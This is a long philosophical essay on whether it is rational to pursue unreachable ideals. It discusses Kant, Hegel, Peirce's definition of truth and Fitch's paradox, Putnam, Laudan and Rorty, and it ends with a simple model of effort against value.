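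Kant is too strict about technical aims. For more than two thousand years, geometers tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle using only a straightedge and compasses. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposed solutions. It had good reason to spend its time on something else, even though Ferdinand von Lindemann did not prove the task impossible until 1882. Kant could reply that people may weigh whether a technical project is worth the time and effort, but may not abandon a duty because success looks unlikely.

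The example also shows that something can be impossible before anyone proves it. In *Kant on Rational Faith and Hope*, Yuen (2022) defends the Attainability Principle, which says that someone can rationally will an end only if they think that it is possible to attain and that they are contributing to it. Some critics object that this entitles people to assume only that their end is not impossible. Yuen replies that "not impossible" and "possible" are equivalent in standard modal logic. They are, but Kant's condition at 6:354 is weaker, because it requires only that nobody has demonstrated the impossibility. Squaring the circle met that condition in 1781 because nobody had yet proved it impossible, although it was.

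At 6:354, Kant makes the duty to pursue perpetual peace conditional on its not having been proved impossible. If his argument about large governments at 6:350 were such a proof, the duty would lapse. One way to reconcile the passages is to read that argument as a forecast rather than a proof. Another is to distinguish a duty to bring about complete peace, which depends on the condition, from a duty to come nearer to peace, which requires only that coming nearer is possible. On this second reading, even a proof that complete peace is impossible would not excuse a government from signing a treaty that would prevent one war.

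The distinction between a duty to realise an ideal and a duty to approach it matters most for ideals we know to be unreachable. These ideals fail Kant's condition, so it cannot support a duty to realise them. The duty can only be to approach them, as with moral perfection, and anyone who asserts it has to show that people can get closer to the ideal and that doing so would be worthwhile. Similarly, Lindemann proved that no one can square the circle with compass and straightedge, but people can still construct a square whose area is within a millionth of the circle's, which is worth doing if they have a use for it.

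Yuen thinks that even this more modest striving requires a kind of faith. His example is an activist who works for lasting world peace without adequate evidence that it is attainable. On his view, if she leaves the "lasting" part to God or to history, she is only wishing for lasting peace, not willing it. Yuen considers Peter Byrne's objection that an author can keep improving a book while knowing that it will never be free of errors. He answers that the author must still trust that the conditions for improvement hold, for example that an editor is willing and able to help. That seems right, but this is only trust that the book can get better, which an author can have while being certain that it will never be perfect.

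### Hegel's objection

The German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel thought that people who devote themselves to endless moral progress cannot seriously want to complete it. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he describes people whose moral outlook closely resembles Kant's. They understand morality as a struggle between duty and inclination, and they try to bring the two into harmony. But if they succeeded, the struggle would end and, by their own understanding, so would morality. They therefore postpone success forever, which means their task must be completed yet must also remain unfinished.

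Hegel calls this manoeuvre "dissemblance" and thinks the postponement reveals it. He adds that moral progress would really be a decrease, because it would bring these people closer to the disappearance of morality. He also argues that morality has no degrees, because there is only one pure duty, and concludes that incomplete morality is immorality.

The objection fails against some people who try to make their own activity unnecessary. The doctors who vaccinated people against smallpox were clearly serious about vaccinating, even though they wanted to end the need for it, and they succeeded in the late 1970s. But they valued vaccination only as a means, whereas the people Hegel describes value the moral struggle above everything else. The Kantian reply therefore has to show that the struggle is not what makes morality valuable.

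Kant's texts provide that reply. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he says that duty involves constraint and so does not apply to holy beings, whom nothing could tempt to break the moral law. Such beings still follow the moral law, but they do not need virtue, by which he means the strength to overcome opposing inclinations. If people became holy, they would go on acting well but would no longer experience morality as commands. A recovering gambler who blocks every betting site on his phone wants the temptation gone, and he would not think he had lost anything of moral value if it never came back.

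Kant also addresses degrees, representing virtue as +*a*, moral weakness as 0 and vice as −*a*. On this scale, a committed swindler is the opposite of an honest person, while someone who resolves to be honest but sometimes gives in to pressure falls between them. A resolution to do one's duty can grow stronger while its content stays the same.

This reply is incomplete, because in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) Kant denies that a person's basic disposition can be partly good and partly evil. He describes moral reform as a single change of heart followed by gradual improvement in conduct. Hegel is therefore right that something in Kant's account of morality does not come in degrees, but the part we can observe does. Hegel's suspicion is still justified about someone who needs the struggle to feel righteous, such as a gambler who keeps betting apps on his phone to prove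 how strong he is.

### Emmet on idealists and cynics

The British philosopher Dorothy Emmet extended Kant's notion of a regulative ideal to politics and religion. In *Regulative Ideals*, a chapter of her book *The Role of the Unrealisable*, Emmet (1994) examines how people use certain concepts when they reflect on what to do, and leaves aside what kind of existence the objects of Kant's ideas might have. Nicholas Rescher had already defended the pursuit of unattainable ideals in *Ethical Idealism* (1987), but Emmet pays particular attention to what happens when people forget that an ideal is unrealisable.

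One of her examples is the General Will, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's term for what citizens will when they consider the common good instead of their private interests. Members of a parliament can use this idea to criticise a tax exemption that benefits only their donors, without claiming that any vote has ever perfectly expressed the General Will. A party that believes it embodies the General Will has no reason to listen to its opponents, since it believes they are opposing the common good.

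Emmet thinks that too many political idealists believe their ideals can be realised, and that they easily become cynics when they find out otherwise. She considers both attitudes mistaken. The cynic still shares the idealist's assumption that an ideal is worthless unless someone can realise it, but no longer hopes that anyone will. On Emmet's view, the tax exemption is just as objectionable after a campaigner learns that no parliament will ever express the General Will. Her account explains why disappointment is a poor reason to abandon an ideal, but not which ideals deserve our loyalty. For that we need an independent reason, such as Kant's prohibition of war.

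### A conversation without limits

The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas tried to find such a reason in the practice of argument. If I tell you that a new road is a bad idea and give you my reasons, I treat you as someone who could be convinced by reasons rather than threats, and I imply that my claim would stand up to objections from anyone else who joined us. Apel argued in *Transformation of Philosophy* (1973) that everyone who argues seriously presupposes an ideal communication community, whose members would understand every argument and judge it on its merits. He derived two duties from this: to ensure that the real human community survives and to bring it closer to the ideal one.

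Habermas described an ideal speech situation in which everyone able to speak may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their own wishes and needs, and no one is prevented by force from doing so. No actual discussion fully meets these conditions. If 200 residents at a meeting about a road each made a one-minute reply to every other resident, the 39,800 replies would take almost 28 days without a break. The meeting would still leave out future residents, whom the road will also affect.

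Habermas held that people who enter into an argument must already suppose that the conditions of the ideal speech situation are sufficiently met, so he did not regard it as merely a regulative principle in Kant's sense. For example, a resident at a public meeting about a new road would stop arguing and consult a lawyer if she knew that the council had bribed the chairman. But people can depend on a supposition that is not entirely true, and they often argue in good faith at meetings they know to be somewhat unfair. It is also doubtful that a supposition made while arguing gives people a duty outside the argument, since someone could accept every rule of discussion and still decide not to discuss the road with the neighbours.

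In *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986), Albrecht Wellmer, a younger philosopher from the same tradition, objected that an ideal communication community would have no need to communicate. People talk because they have different experiences, misunderstand one another and do not know what the other person will say. If they understood one another completely, they would have nothing left to clear up. Realising the ideal would therefore abolish the activity it was supposed to perfect, much as Hegel thought that completed moral progress would abolish morality.

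The objection is strong against Apel's version, which includes complete mutual understanding, but weaker against the conditions Habermas lists. If the residents had equal chances to speak and nobody threatened them, they would still disagree about the road and would probably discuss it more. Habermas later warned against treating the ideal speech situation as something people should try to bring about. Someone can accept Wellmer's objection and still have a duty to stop the chairman from silencing the tenants, because that duty depends on what is wrong with silencing people, not on whether perfect communication is possible or desirable.

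## How did Peirce and later philosophers of science use unreachable ideals?

Apel took his ideal communication community from Charles Sanders Peirce, who had described inquiry as the work of a community without definite limits. Peirce spent some thirty years as a scientist with the United States Coast Survey, where he measured gravity by timing pendulums, and his best-known illustration of truth is also a measurement.

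### Four ways to settle an opinion

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce compares four methods of settling what to believe. People who use the method of tenacity cling to the opinions they already have and avoid anything that might unsettle them. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches one doctrine and punishes anyone who rejects it. People who use the *a priori* method adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Plato, for example, found it agreeable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony.

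All three methods can produce firm beliefs, and Peirce remarks that massacres have settled opinion in whole countries. But the beliefs become unstable once people notice that others think differently. If someone realises that he would have held the opposite view had he grown up elsewhere, he has a reason to doubt his own.

The method of science should avoid this problem because something outside our thinking determines the result. Peirce assumes that what real things are like doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them, and that they affect our senses according to regular laws. People who understand these laws can work back from different sensations to the same object. If I look at a coin from directly above, I see a circle, and you see an ellipse from across the table. Given the laws of perspective, we both conclude that the coin is round. Peirce expects anyone who has enough experience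 and reasons well enough to reach the same conclusion.

Peirce admits that investigators cannot use the method to prove the assumption behind it, but he adds that using the method never gives them a reason to doubt it. This offers limited reassurance, because investigators who assume that a question has a single answer will treat continuing disagreement as a sign that they need to do more work. They are therefore unlikely to count anything as evidence against the assumption.

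In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce uses the speed of light as an example. One investigator calculates it from observations of Venus crossing the Sun and the aberration of starlight, a small shift in the stars' apparent positions due to the Earth's motion. The aberration shows that light travels about 10,000 times as fast as the Earth. The crossings give the size of the Earth's orbit and so the Earth's speed, about 30 km per second, which makes the speed of light about 300,000 km per second. Another investigator times the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each investigator improves their method.

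The history of measuring the speed of light supports Peirce. Hippolyte Fizeau got about 315,000 km per second in 1849 with a toothed wheel, and Léon Foucault got 298,000 in 1862 with a rotating mirror. In 1879, the year after Peirce's article, Albert Michelson got about 299,900. The modern value is 299,792, so the errors were about 5 per cent, 0.6 per cent and 0.04 per cent.

Peirce concludes that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever this opinion represents. Philosophers often call this opinion the ideal limit of inquiry. By "fated" Peirce means that investigators would reach it from any starting point if they went on long enough, not that they will go on that long. He allows that everyone might accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. If a government shot every physicist who disputed that light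 travels at 250,000 km per second, the survivors might all agree on that figure. It would still be false, because further investigation would overturn it.

### The hairs on Caesar's head

According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Julius Caesar combed his thinning hair forward to hide his baldness. On the morning of his murder in 44 BC, he had a definite number of hairs on his head, either odd or even, and as far as we know, nobody counted them. The light that bounced off his head in the open air is now more than 2,000 light years away, and nothing can overtake it.

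If the number was odd, no investigation we could begin now would lead people to believe this, so by Peirce's definition it isn't true that the number was odd. It also isn't true that the number was even, although it must have been one or the other.

Peirce raises this objection himself, mentioning the forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients. He replies that we have no right to suppose that any given question would remain unanswered if people investigated it far enough. He points out that until recently nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. The French philosopher Auguste Comte had declared in 1835 that nobody ever would, but within thirty years astronomers were identifying chemical elements from dark lines in the spectra of stars.

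This is good advice against giving up too early, but it doesn't save the definition. In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick objects that Peirce needs a reason to believe inquirers would recover every lost fact, and that our being unable to prove that any particular fact is unrecoverable doesn't give him one. Klemick's example, from the Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak, is the number of times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945.

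A defender of Peirce could say that the inquiry need not begin now. A barber could have counted Caesar's hairs that morning, and he would have found an odd number. This reply goes beyond what Peirce wrote. It would account for the truth that the number was odd, but not for the truth that the number was odd and nobody ever knew it. If the barber had counted, he would have known the number was odd, so it would have been false that nobody ever knew.

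### Fitch's paradox

The American logician Frederic Fitch published a general version of this argument in 1963. It shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time. Let Kp mean "somebody at some time knows that p", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The argument then assumes that, for any p, if p then ◇Kp.

1. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it: p and not-Kp.
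2. By the assumption, it is possible to know this: ◇K(p and not-Kp).
3. But anyone who knew it would know both halves: Kp and K(not-Kp).
4. Whatever people know is true, so the second half gives not-Kp. Together with Kp, this is a contradiction.
5. So nobody can know "p and not-Kp", which conflicts with line 2. The supposition in line 1 is therefore false, and if p is true, somebody at some time knows it.

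Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, since there is surely some truth that nobody ever knows, such as whether Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs. Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, explains why the proof threatens Peirce in particular. If the truth is what people would believe after enough inquiry, it must be possible to believe it. A true belief reached through proper inquiry also has the justification that knowledge requires. So Peirce has to say that people can know every truth, which is enough for Fitch's proof.

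Peirce also held that facts about what would happen are as real as facts about what does happen. He could therefore say that somebody really does know every truth, namely the inquirers who would exist if inquiry went on long enough. Dabay replies that this only postpones the problem, because the proof also applies to actual knowledge and still implies that some actual person knows whether Caesar had an odd number of hairs.

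### From a definition to a hope

In his later writings, Peirce says more cautiously that we cannot be sure the community of inquirers will ever settle any given question. When we take up a question, we are entitled only to hope that it will. He does not even assume that every question has a true answer, because an inquiry into one question implies nothing about unrelated ones.

In Kant's terms, the principle that every question has an answer that enough inquiry would reach is constitutive, because it is a claim about all questions. The instruction to investigate a particular question in the hope that inquiry will settle it is regulative. A historian trying to date a letter can follow this instruction without having any opinion on whether inquiry could settle how many hairs Caesar had.

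Peirce denied that inquirers are entitled to believe an assumption just because inquiry requires it. In 1901 he wrote, "I do not admit that indispensability is any ground of belief." He explained that if he had written cheques for $500, it might be indispensable that he had $500 in the bank, but this had never affected his balance.

The change is less complete than it looks, because Peirce went on using the old definition. In 1905 he wrote that if opinion on a question would never stop swinging back and forth, even in the most favourable circumstances, the question has no true answer. He could consistently define truth as what inquirers would finally believe and merely hope that there is some truth about the letter. But that hope does nothing to solve the problem of Caesar's hairs, which comes from the definition.

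### Assumption, hinge or hope?

Peirce scholars disagree about how to classify the claim that people would come to believe any truth if they inquired long enough and well enough.

Reyes Cárdenas (2017), in *Truth, Inquiry and the Settlement of Belief*, describes how Misak weakens Peirce's definition of truth. A definition would say that a claim is true if and only if inquirers would end up believing it. Misak keeps only the conditional that if a claim is true, inquirers would end up believing it. On her reading, Peirce describes a consequence of truth and doesn't tell us what truth is. She hopes this avoids the problem of lost facts, but the conditional she keeps causes that problem. It implies that if the number of hairs was odd, inquirers would come to believe that it was, but they wouldn't. The conditional is defensible only as an assumption inquirers make about the questions they investigate,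 not as a law about all truths. Misak does say that we must assume it, which supports this interpretation.

The British philosopher Christopher Hookway avoids the problem more directly. On his reading, Peirce describes what people commit themselves to when they accept a claim as true. An engineer who accepts that a bridge is safe commits herself to expecting that further tests will confirm it, but the test results aren't what makes the bridge safe. Similarly, nobody is in a position to accept that Caesar had an odd number of hairs, but it may still be true.

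Klemick objects that this reading doesn't fit what Peirce wrote. In a 1901 dictionary article, Peirce wrote that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" consists in the fact that the further we pushed our studies, the more strongly that conclusion would force itself on us. Together with the 1905 remark, this suggests that Peirce took the link between truth and inquiry to be part of what "true" means. Klemick considers such a theory of truth implausible but argues that we don't need it to explain why inquiry is reasonable.

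Howat, in *Regulative Assumptions, Hinge Propositions and the Peircean Conception of Truth*, defends the link between truth and inquiry with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A hinge proposition is a claim that people can neither support nor seriously doubt, because everything they might use as evidence is less certain than the claim. Wittgenstein's example is that his name is Ludwig Wittgenstein. If he began to doubt this, he could no longer trust any other judgement. Howat gives the link between truth and inquiry the same status, since inquiring would make no sense if we doubted that inquiry leads to the truth.

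But people often investigate questions they doubt they can answer. A detective may reopen a forty-year-old murder case without suffering a mental collapse, even though she thinks the evidence is probably gone. Howat could reply that she still trusts inquiry in general. Klemick's more important objection is that our inability to doubt something is a fact about our psychology, not the kind of reason Peirce was looking for.

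Klemick finds the reason in Peirce's comparison with whist, a card game for two pairs of partners. Suppose each player has three cards left, and the player who leads can win the trick she needs only if her partner holds the ace. She should play as if he holds it, even though she has no evidence that he does. Her reason is practical, since she wants to win and no choice of card will help her if he doesn't have the ace.

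Howat doubted that Peirce could distinguish such a hope from a belief, because Peirce thought of belief largely as a readiness to act. The example of the whist player shows how they differ. If she believed that her partner had the ace, she would bet money on it at suitable odds. Since she only hopes so, she uses the assumption to choose her card but, as Klemick notes, should not use it to decide whether to bet on the hand.

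Not every hope justifies acting as if it were true. Klemick imagines a lottery with ten tickets at $1 each and a prize of $1 million. It is reasonable to buy a ticket and hope to win, but not to put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw, because the deposit doesn't improve the buyer's chances. But a general who has to capture a position to save his country must plan as if he could capture it, because without a plan he certainly won't. Klemick adds that such a hope is easier to defend if the evidence is neutral and the stakes are very high.

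The general hope that people can discover some truths meets these conditions. Without it we would have no reason to inquire, and so no way to tell which actions are reasonable. No one could have evidence against it, because that evidence would itself be a discovered truth. The hope of answering a particular question needs its own justification. The detective has one if a murderer may still be free, but someone who wants to spend a career on Caesar's hairs doesn't, because little depends on the answer and the evidence suggests that nobody will find it.

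This also gives a simple answer to Fitch. His proof assumes that every truth is knowable, and someone who only hopes to answer the question they are investigating has not assumed that.

Dabay keeps more of Peirce's theory but treats the inquirers at the end of inquiry as a regulative ideal, rather than as people who will exist or would exist in certain circumstances. Inquiry never finishes, because new evidence can always strengthen the case for a belief. Dabay reserves "knowledge" for perfect justification, which only an ideal inquirer could have. Fitch's assumption is then false of real people, who can know hardly anything in this sense. It is true of the ideal inquirer, and her knowing every truth isn't paradoxical because she represents what we aspire to.

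A serious drawback of this usage is that no chemist knows that water contains hydrogen. Dabay softens this by saying that real people can still find justification for every truth, and that Fitch's proof doesn't carry over to justification because people can have good reasons to believe something false. This blocks line 4, but Caesar's hairs are also a counterexample to the claim about justification, since nobody today has any evidence for "odd" over "even". It is also hard to see how anyone could have good reasons to believe some truths, such as "It will rain on Friday and nobody will ever have a good reason to think so". Any good reason to believe the first half would be evidence against the second.

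### What makes a disagreement matter?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that Peirce's notion of truth cannot explain why people try to resolve their disagreements. In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), he imagines speakers who criticise one another only for being insincere or for having poor grounds. If one says a bridge is safe and another says it isn't, neither can criticise the other as long as both are sincere and have decent grounds. They treat the disagreement as we treat a difference in taste, such as one person preferring coffee and another preferring tea.

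Real speakers also hold that if the bridge is not safe, the person who called it safe has made a mistake, however careful he was. Price calls this norm's effect "friction", because it makes disagreement uncomfortable and gives people a reason to argue. He denies that Peirce can supply it. If we told Price's imaginary speakers what inquirers would believe in the end, they could reply that those inquirers are entitled to their opinion too. Only people who already think that a disagreement needs resolving have a reason to keep inquiring until they agree, so in Price's view Peirce assumes this attitude to disagreement when he should explain it.

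Albert Atkin replied in *Intellectual Hope as Convenient Friction* (2015) that the hope Peirce describes can provide the friction. If two engineers hope that inquiry will settle whether the bridge is safe, they cannot be content to disagree, because they are hoping for a single answer and at least one of them will have to change her mind.

The reply works for questions that people have taken up, but the norm Price describes seems to extend further. If you guess that Caesar had an odd number of hairs and I guess an even number, we have no hope of settling it and no wish to try. We still think one of us is wrong, which we wouldn't think if you preferred coffee and I preferred tea. So Atkin can explain why people work to resolve disagreements, but the idea that one side is mistaken doesn't depend on any hope of finding out which.

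According to Knowles (2026), the American pragmatist Richard Rorty, in his dispute with Price, agreed that truth cannot be reduced to justification or usefulness but denied that it is a norm or goal of inquiry. One of his reasons was that people can only work towards something they could recognise.

### Putnam's frictionless planes

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions for judging it. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which don't exist either but which physicists can approximate very closely.

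The comparison works well for some statements. A puck sliding across a level surface at 5 metres per second stops after about 13 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.1, after 127 metres if it is 0.01, and after about 1.3 km if it is 0.001. The distance grows without limit as friction falls, so we can say what would happen with no friction, although nobody has seen it. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether there is a chair in the study can go in, turn on the light and put on her glasses. Each step brings her closer to ideal conditions, and she soon has no reason to take another. Putnam later explained that he had meant good conditions of this kind for each statement, not a single situation in which someone could answer every question.

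However, physicists can measure friction, while nobody can tell even roughly how far we are from ideal conditions for judging a theory of the early universe, because we don't know which instruments or concepts we lack.

Putnam gave up the proposal in the 1990s, partly because he came to think that some statements could be true even though nobody could ever verify them. One of his examples was the statement that there happens to be no intelligent life beyond the Earth. If that is true, no one could establish it, because there would always be more places to look.

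He also found the account circular. Someone can have every impression of standing in a well-lit study while she is dreaming. Whether her conditions are good depends on how she is actually related to the room, but Putnam had hoped to explain this relation between mind and world by appealing to good conditions.

These objections refute a theory of what truth is, but the advice to improve the conditions under which we judge is still good, even if the best-placed observer would miss some truths.

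### Weisberg's complete model

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the American philosopher Michael Weisberg applies the notion of a regulative ideal to scientific modeling, a more limited subject than truth. One of the ideals he discusses as guides for scientists building models is completeness. No scientist could build a complete model, because it would have to include every property of the thing it represents and every outside influence on it, all with unlimited precision.

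Weisberg gives this ideal two functions. Scientists can use it to rank the models they have, and those who adopt it should keep adding detail and precision. He compares the second function to Kant's regulative ideals.

Peirce's pendulums show how this works. In the simplest model, the time for one full swing depends only on the length of the pendulum and the strength of gravity:

T = 2π√(L/g)

For a pendulum 1 metre long, the simple formula gives a period of 2.006 seconds, but it assumes a very narrow swing. If the pendulum swings out 20 degrees to each side, the true period is about 2.021 seconds, and a clock built on the formula would lose about 11 minutes a day. The formula also ignores the air, which buoys up a brass weight slightly and makes the clock lose about another 6 seconds a day. Peirce found that the stand holding his pendulum also swayed a little with each swing, which lengthened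 the period and made gravity appear weaker than it was. There are endless further influences, such as the expansion of the rod in warm weather and the pull of the Moon.

Completeness gives a clear ranking here, because a model that includes the width of the swing and the air contains everything in the simple model and more. But if one model includes ten influences roughly and another includes three very precisely, the ideal does not determine which is closer to completeness until someone decides how to weigh precision against the number of influences. Modellers therefore need a way to measure closeness as well as an ideal, as do people comparing hand-drawn circles. Karl Popper faced a similar problem when he tried to define closeness to the truth for whole theories.

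Scientists can also have good reasons not to aim for completeness. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom is just an arrow that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Physicists use it to explain why magnets lose their magnetism when they become hot enough. Adding the details of real iron would make the model more complete, but it would obscure the fact that very different materials lose their magnetism in the same way. Weisberg accepts that no single model can serve all of scientists' different aims equally well. Kant thought that reason itself obliges us to seek complete unity, whereas a modeller has a reason to seek completeness only if she wants what the extra detail would give her.

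## Is it irrational to pursue a goal known to be unreachable?

The American philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought it irrational to pursue a goal known to be unreachable. In *Science and Values* (1984), he argued that scientists should give up any goal that they cannot achieve, cannot clearly describe, or could not recognise once achieved. He believed truth was one of these goals.

### Laudan's case

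For Laudan, people are rational when they have good reason to think their actions are an effective way to get what they want. He applies this to the rules of scientific method. Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions made only to save a theory from an awkward result. As Freedman explains in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (2006), Laudan reads this as conditional advice to avoid such hypotheses if you want theories that run a high risk of refutation. Someone with a different goal may have no reason to follow the rule.

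If rules depend on goals in this way, almost any method could pass as scientific unless goals also have to meet some standard. In *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, Cíntora (1999) imagines a creationist who wants theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that goal, rejecting most of geology would be rational. Laudan therefore requires scientific goals to be consistent with one another and with the best past work in the field, which excludes the creationist's goal. He also requires them to be achievable, and this requirement threatens ideals. He calls goals that fail it utopian and distinguishes three kinds.

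A goal is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. Laudan's example is being in two places at once. Cíntora adds certainty that a law holds everywhere in an immense universe, since nobody could check every instance.

A goal is semantically utopian if its supporters cannot say clearly what it is. Laudan gives simplicity and elegance as examples. Most physicists would call a straight line simpler than a sine wave, but they can't mean that it has fewer adjustable numbers, because y = mx + c and y = A sin(Bx) each have two.

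A goal is epistemically utopian if its supporters can define it but have no criterion for telling when they have reached it. Laudan argues that truth, understood as agreement between a theory and the world, is such a goal. We can say what it would mean for a theory of the early universe to match what happened, but we couldn't distinguish a true theory from a false one that fitted every observation we could make.

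Laudan writes that we usually regard people who earnestly attempt the impossible as "bizarre, if not pathological". His argument is strongest for goals like being in two places at once, because such goals don't help anyone choose what to do. For example, someone who wants to be in both London and Leeds at noon gets no closer by taking the train than by staying at home.

The argument is weaker for the other kinds of goal. In *Epistemic Values in Science*, Iranzo (1995) agrees that people should drop demonstrably utopian goals, but doubts that science can demonstrate much about goals. He thinks vagueness is a reason to clarify a goal before judging it, and he finds the charge of epistemic utopianism very controversial.

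Freedman discusses the philosopher Harvey Siegel's objection that science may show that a goal is impossible but cannot show that nobody ought to pursue it. She replies on Laudan's behalf that scientists do criticise one another's goals as unrealisable, and that a philosopher who takes standards from scientific practice may take this one too. But she recognises that the standard then applies only as long as scientists keep using it. Any more general reason to avoid unreachable goals has to come from Laudan's idea that rational people fit their means to their ends.

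### Would we recognise the truth?

Richard Rorty also rejected truth as a goal, and for a similar reason. Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, quotes his 1995 argument. If I have a specific doubt about whether one of my beliefs is true, I can resolve it only by asking whether the belief is justified, which means looking for more reasons for and against it. So seeking true beliefs involves doing the same things as seeking justified beliefs. Rorty thinks a difference that doesn't matter in practice shouldn't matter in philosophy either.

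*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) illustrates this with an ancient archer who thinks she is trying both to hit the bull's-eye and to please the goddess Diana. Since Diana doesn't exist, the archer is really only trying to hit the bull's-eye. Rorty thinks scientists who believe they are pursuing truth as well as justification make the same mistake. In his view, calling "Snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white, so truth isn't a further property that a justified belief might have or lack.

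Olsson takes the main point to be that we can't recognise when we have reached a true belief rather than just a justified one. If I have a well-justified belief that my train leaves at 9.15, I can't tell whether it is also true. Rorty prefers the goal of justification because it gives clearer directions. Olsson replies that people also need motivation, and that a goal they could not recognise may provide more of it. His example, which he first uses against a similar argument of Peirce's, is an unreliable meter for a dangerous pollutant. A technician could aim simply to use the meter, or to use it and correctly determine whether the air is safe. She can't tell afterwards whether she has achieved the second goal, but it is more inspiring than the first.

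Olsson's example can be taken further. A technician who wants the right answer has a reason to take a second reading, while one who only wants to use the meter is done after the first. So two goals may call for different actions even if their end results look the same.

Rorty could answer that someone who wants a justified belief would take the second reading too. But he understands justification as acceptability to an audience, and it can be easier to satisfy an audience than to find the truth. A drug company that only wants to justify its claims to a committee could look for a more lenient committee, but that would not help a patient who wants to know whether the drug will damage her liver. Rorty might say that the patient is asking what a better-informed audience would accept. However, he also says that for any audience we can imagine a better-informed one, so she has replaced truth with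 another standard that nobody could recognise having met.

Laudan and Rorty also put too much weight on recognising that a goal has been reached. Cíntora asks whether Laudan's "criterion" has to be infallible, and whether being able to tell that one is getting closer would be enough. Proofreaders, for example, can never be certain that a book contains no misprints, but they can estimate how many remain. Suppose one proofreader finds 30 misprints and another, working separately, finds 24, including 20 of the same ones. The second found two thirds of the first one's misprints, so her 24 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would make the total about 36. Together they have found 34, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that all misprints are equally easy to spot, which they aren't, but it still gives the publisher a fair idea of how close the book is to perfect.

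Olsson also reports an objection from the philosopher Peter Kroes, who thinks it dangerous to combine strong motivation with a goal that people cannot recognise. They may convince themselves that they have reached the truth and then defend it almost regardless of the consequences. Olsson answers that, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, ordinary research depends on scientists being strongly committed to their theories. That may be true of laboratory research, but Kroes was also thinking of religious dogmatism. A better answer is that the danger comes from believing that one has reached the goal, as in Emmet's example of a party that thinks it embodies the General Will. People who accept that they could not recognise the final truth have the least excuse for believing they have reached it.

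### When getting closer is enough

Cíntora's main objection is that Laudan confuses achieving a goal with promoting it. In one place, Laudan calls a goal irrational if we can't think of any action that would promote it, and in another he calls a goal utopian if we can't achieve it. Many goals are impossible to achieve but easy to promote. No government will ever make a society perfectly just, but it can stop judges from taking bribes. Cíntora accepts that it may be irrational to pursue a goal that we can neither reach nor approach. But he says that giving up a valuable goal just because we can't fully reach it is like throwing a tantrum.

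A small model shows when this reply works. Suppose that effort *e* brings someone to a fraction *a* of an ideal:

a = 1 − 1/(1 + e)

With no effort, *a* is 0. More effort always increases *a*, but no finite effort brings it to 1. Suppose also that equal increases in *a* are equally valuable, so the value is 10*a*, and that each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the net value.

| Effort (e) | Fraction of the ideal (a) | Value (10a) | Net value (10a − e) |
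|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 9.50 | −9.50 |

Someone who gives up because the ideal is unreachable gains nothing, while someone who puts in 2 units of effort has a net gain of 4.67. The best amount of effort is √10 − 1, or about 2.16 units, which brings them about 68 per cent of the way to the ideal. Past that point, each extra unit of effort outweighs the benefit it adds, and anyone who puts in more than 9 units ends up worse off than if they had not tried at all. Pursuing an unreachable ideal can therefore be rational even when pursuing it as far as possible is not.

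If all the value lies at *a* = 1 instead, any effort is wasted, so the best effort is 0. A geometer who wanted only an exact method of squaring the circle was in this position, and he had no reason to continue once he knew about Lindemann's proof.

In an intermediate case, anyone who gets at least 90 per cent of the way to the goal gains the full value of 10, and anyone who falls short gains nothing. Reaching that threshold means giving up 9 units, so the attempt is worthwhile. If the threshold is 95 per cent, reaching it means giving up 19 units, and the attempt is no longer worthwhile. Both thresholds are within reach, so being able to achieve a goal doesn't guarantee that it is worth pursuing. That depends on how the value gained and the amount given up change on the way to the goal.

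*Are Impossible Goals Rational?* (Cíntora, 2006) counts a valuable but impossible goal as rational only if people can approach it without a known limit. This seems stricter than necessary. Suppose that in the model nobody could get past 80 per cent of the ideal, so that every value of *a* is a fifth lower. One unit of effort would then produce a value of 4 at a cost of 1, so it would still be worthwhile.

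The model depends on the assumptions that people can measure their progress and that getting closer to the goal is always better. Both are often false, and we cannot determine when they hold from Cíntora's distinction or the arithmetic.

### Why not aim lower?

If the best available result is 68 per cent of the ideal, it may seem more sensible to aim for that result instead. People could reach it, so Laudan would not object to it as a goal.

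Cíntora answers that we often don't know how far to weaken an ideal. His examples include self-knowledge and a loving attitude towards others. A mother who asked how loving she had to be would be unlikely to get a useful answer, and any figure she chose would seem arbitrary. He concludes that we have to aim at the ideal itself, because no weaker version is acceptable.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because people can decide when to stop without choosing a target in advance. They can take another step whenever the value it adds outweighs the extra effort. In the model, going from 1 to 2 units of effort adds 1.67 to the value, which outweighs the 1 extra unit of effort, so it is worth doing. Going from 2 to 3 adds only 0.83, so it isn't. Someone who follows this rule in whole steps stops at 2 without having chosen 67 per cent as a goal or tried to reach 100.

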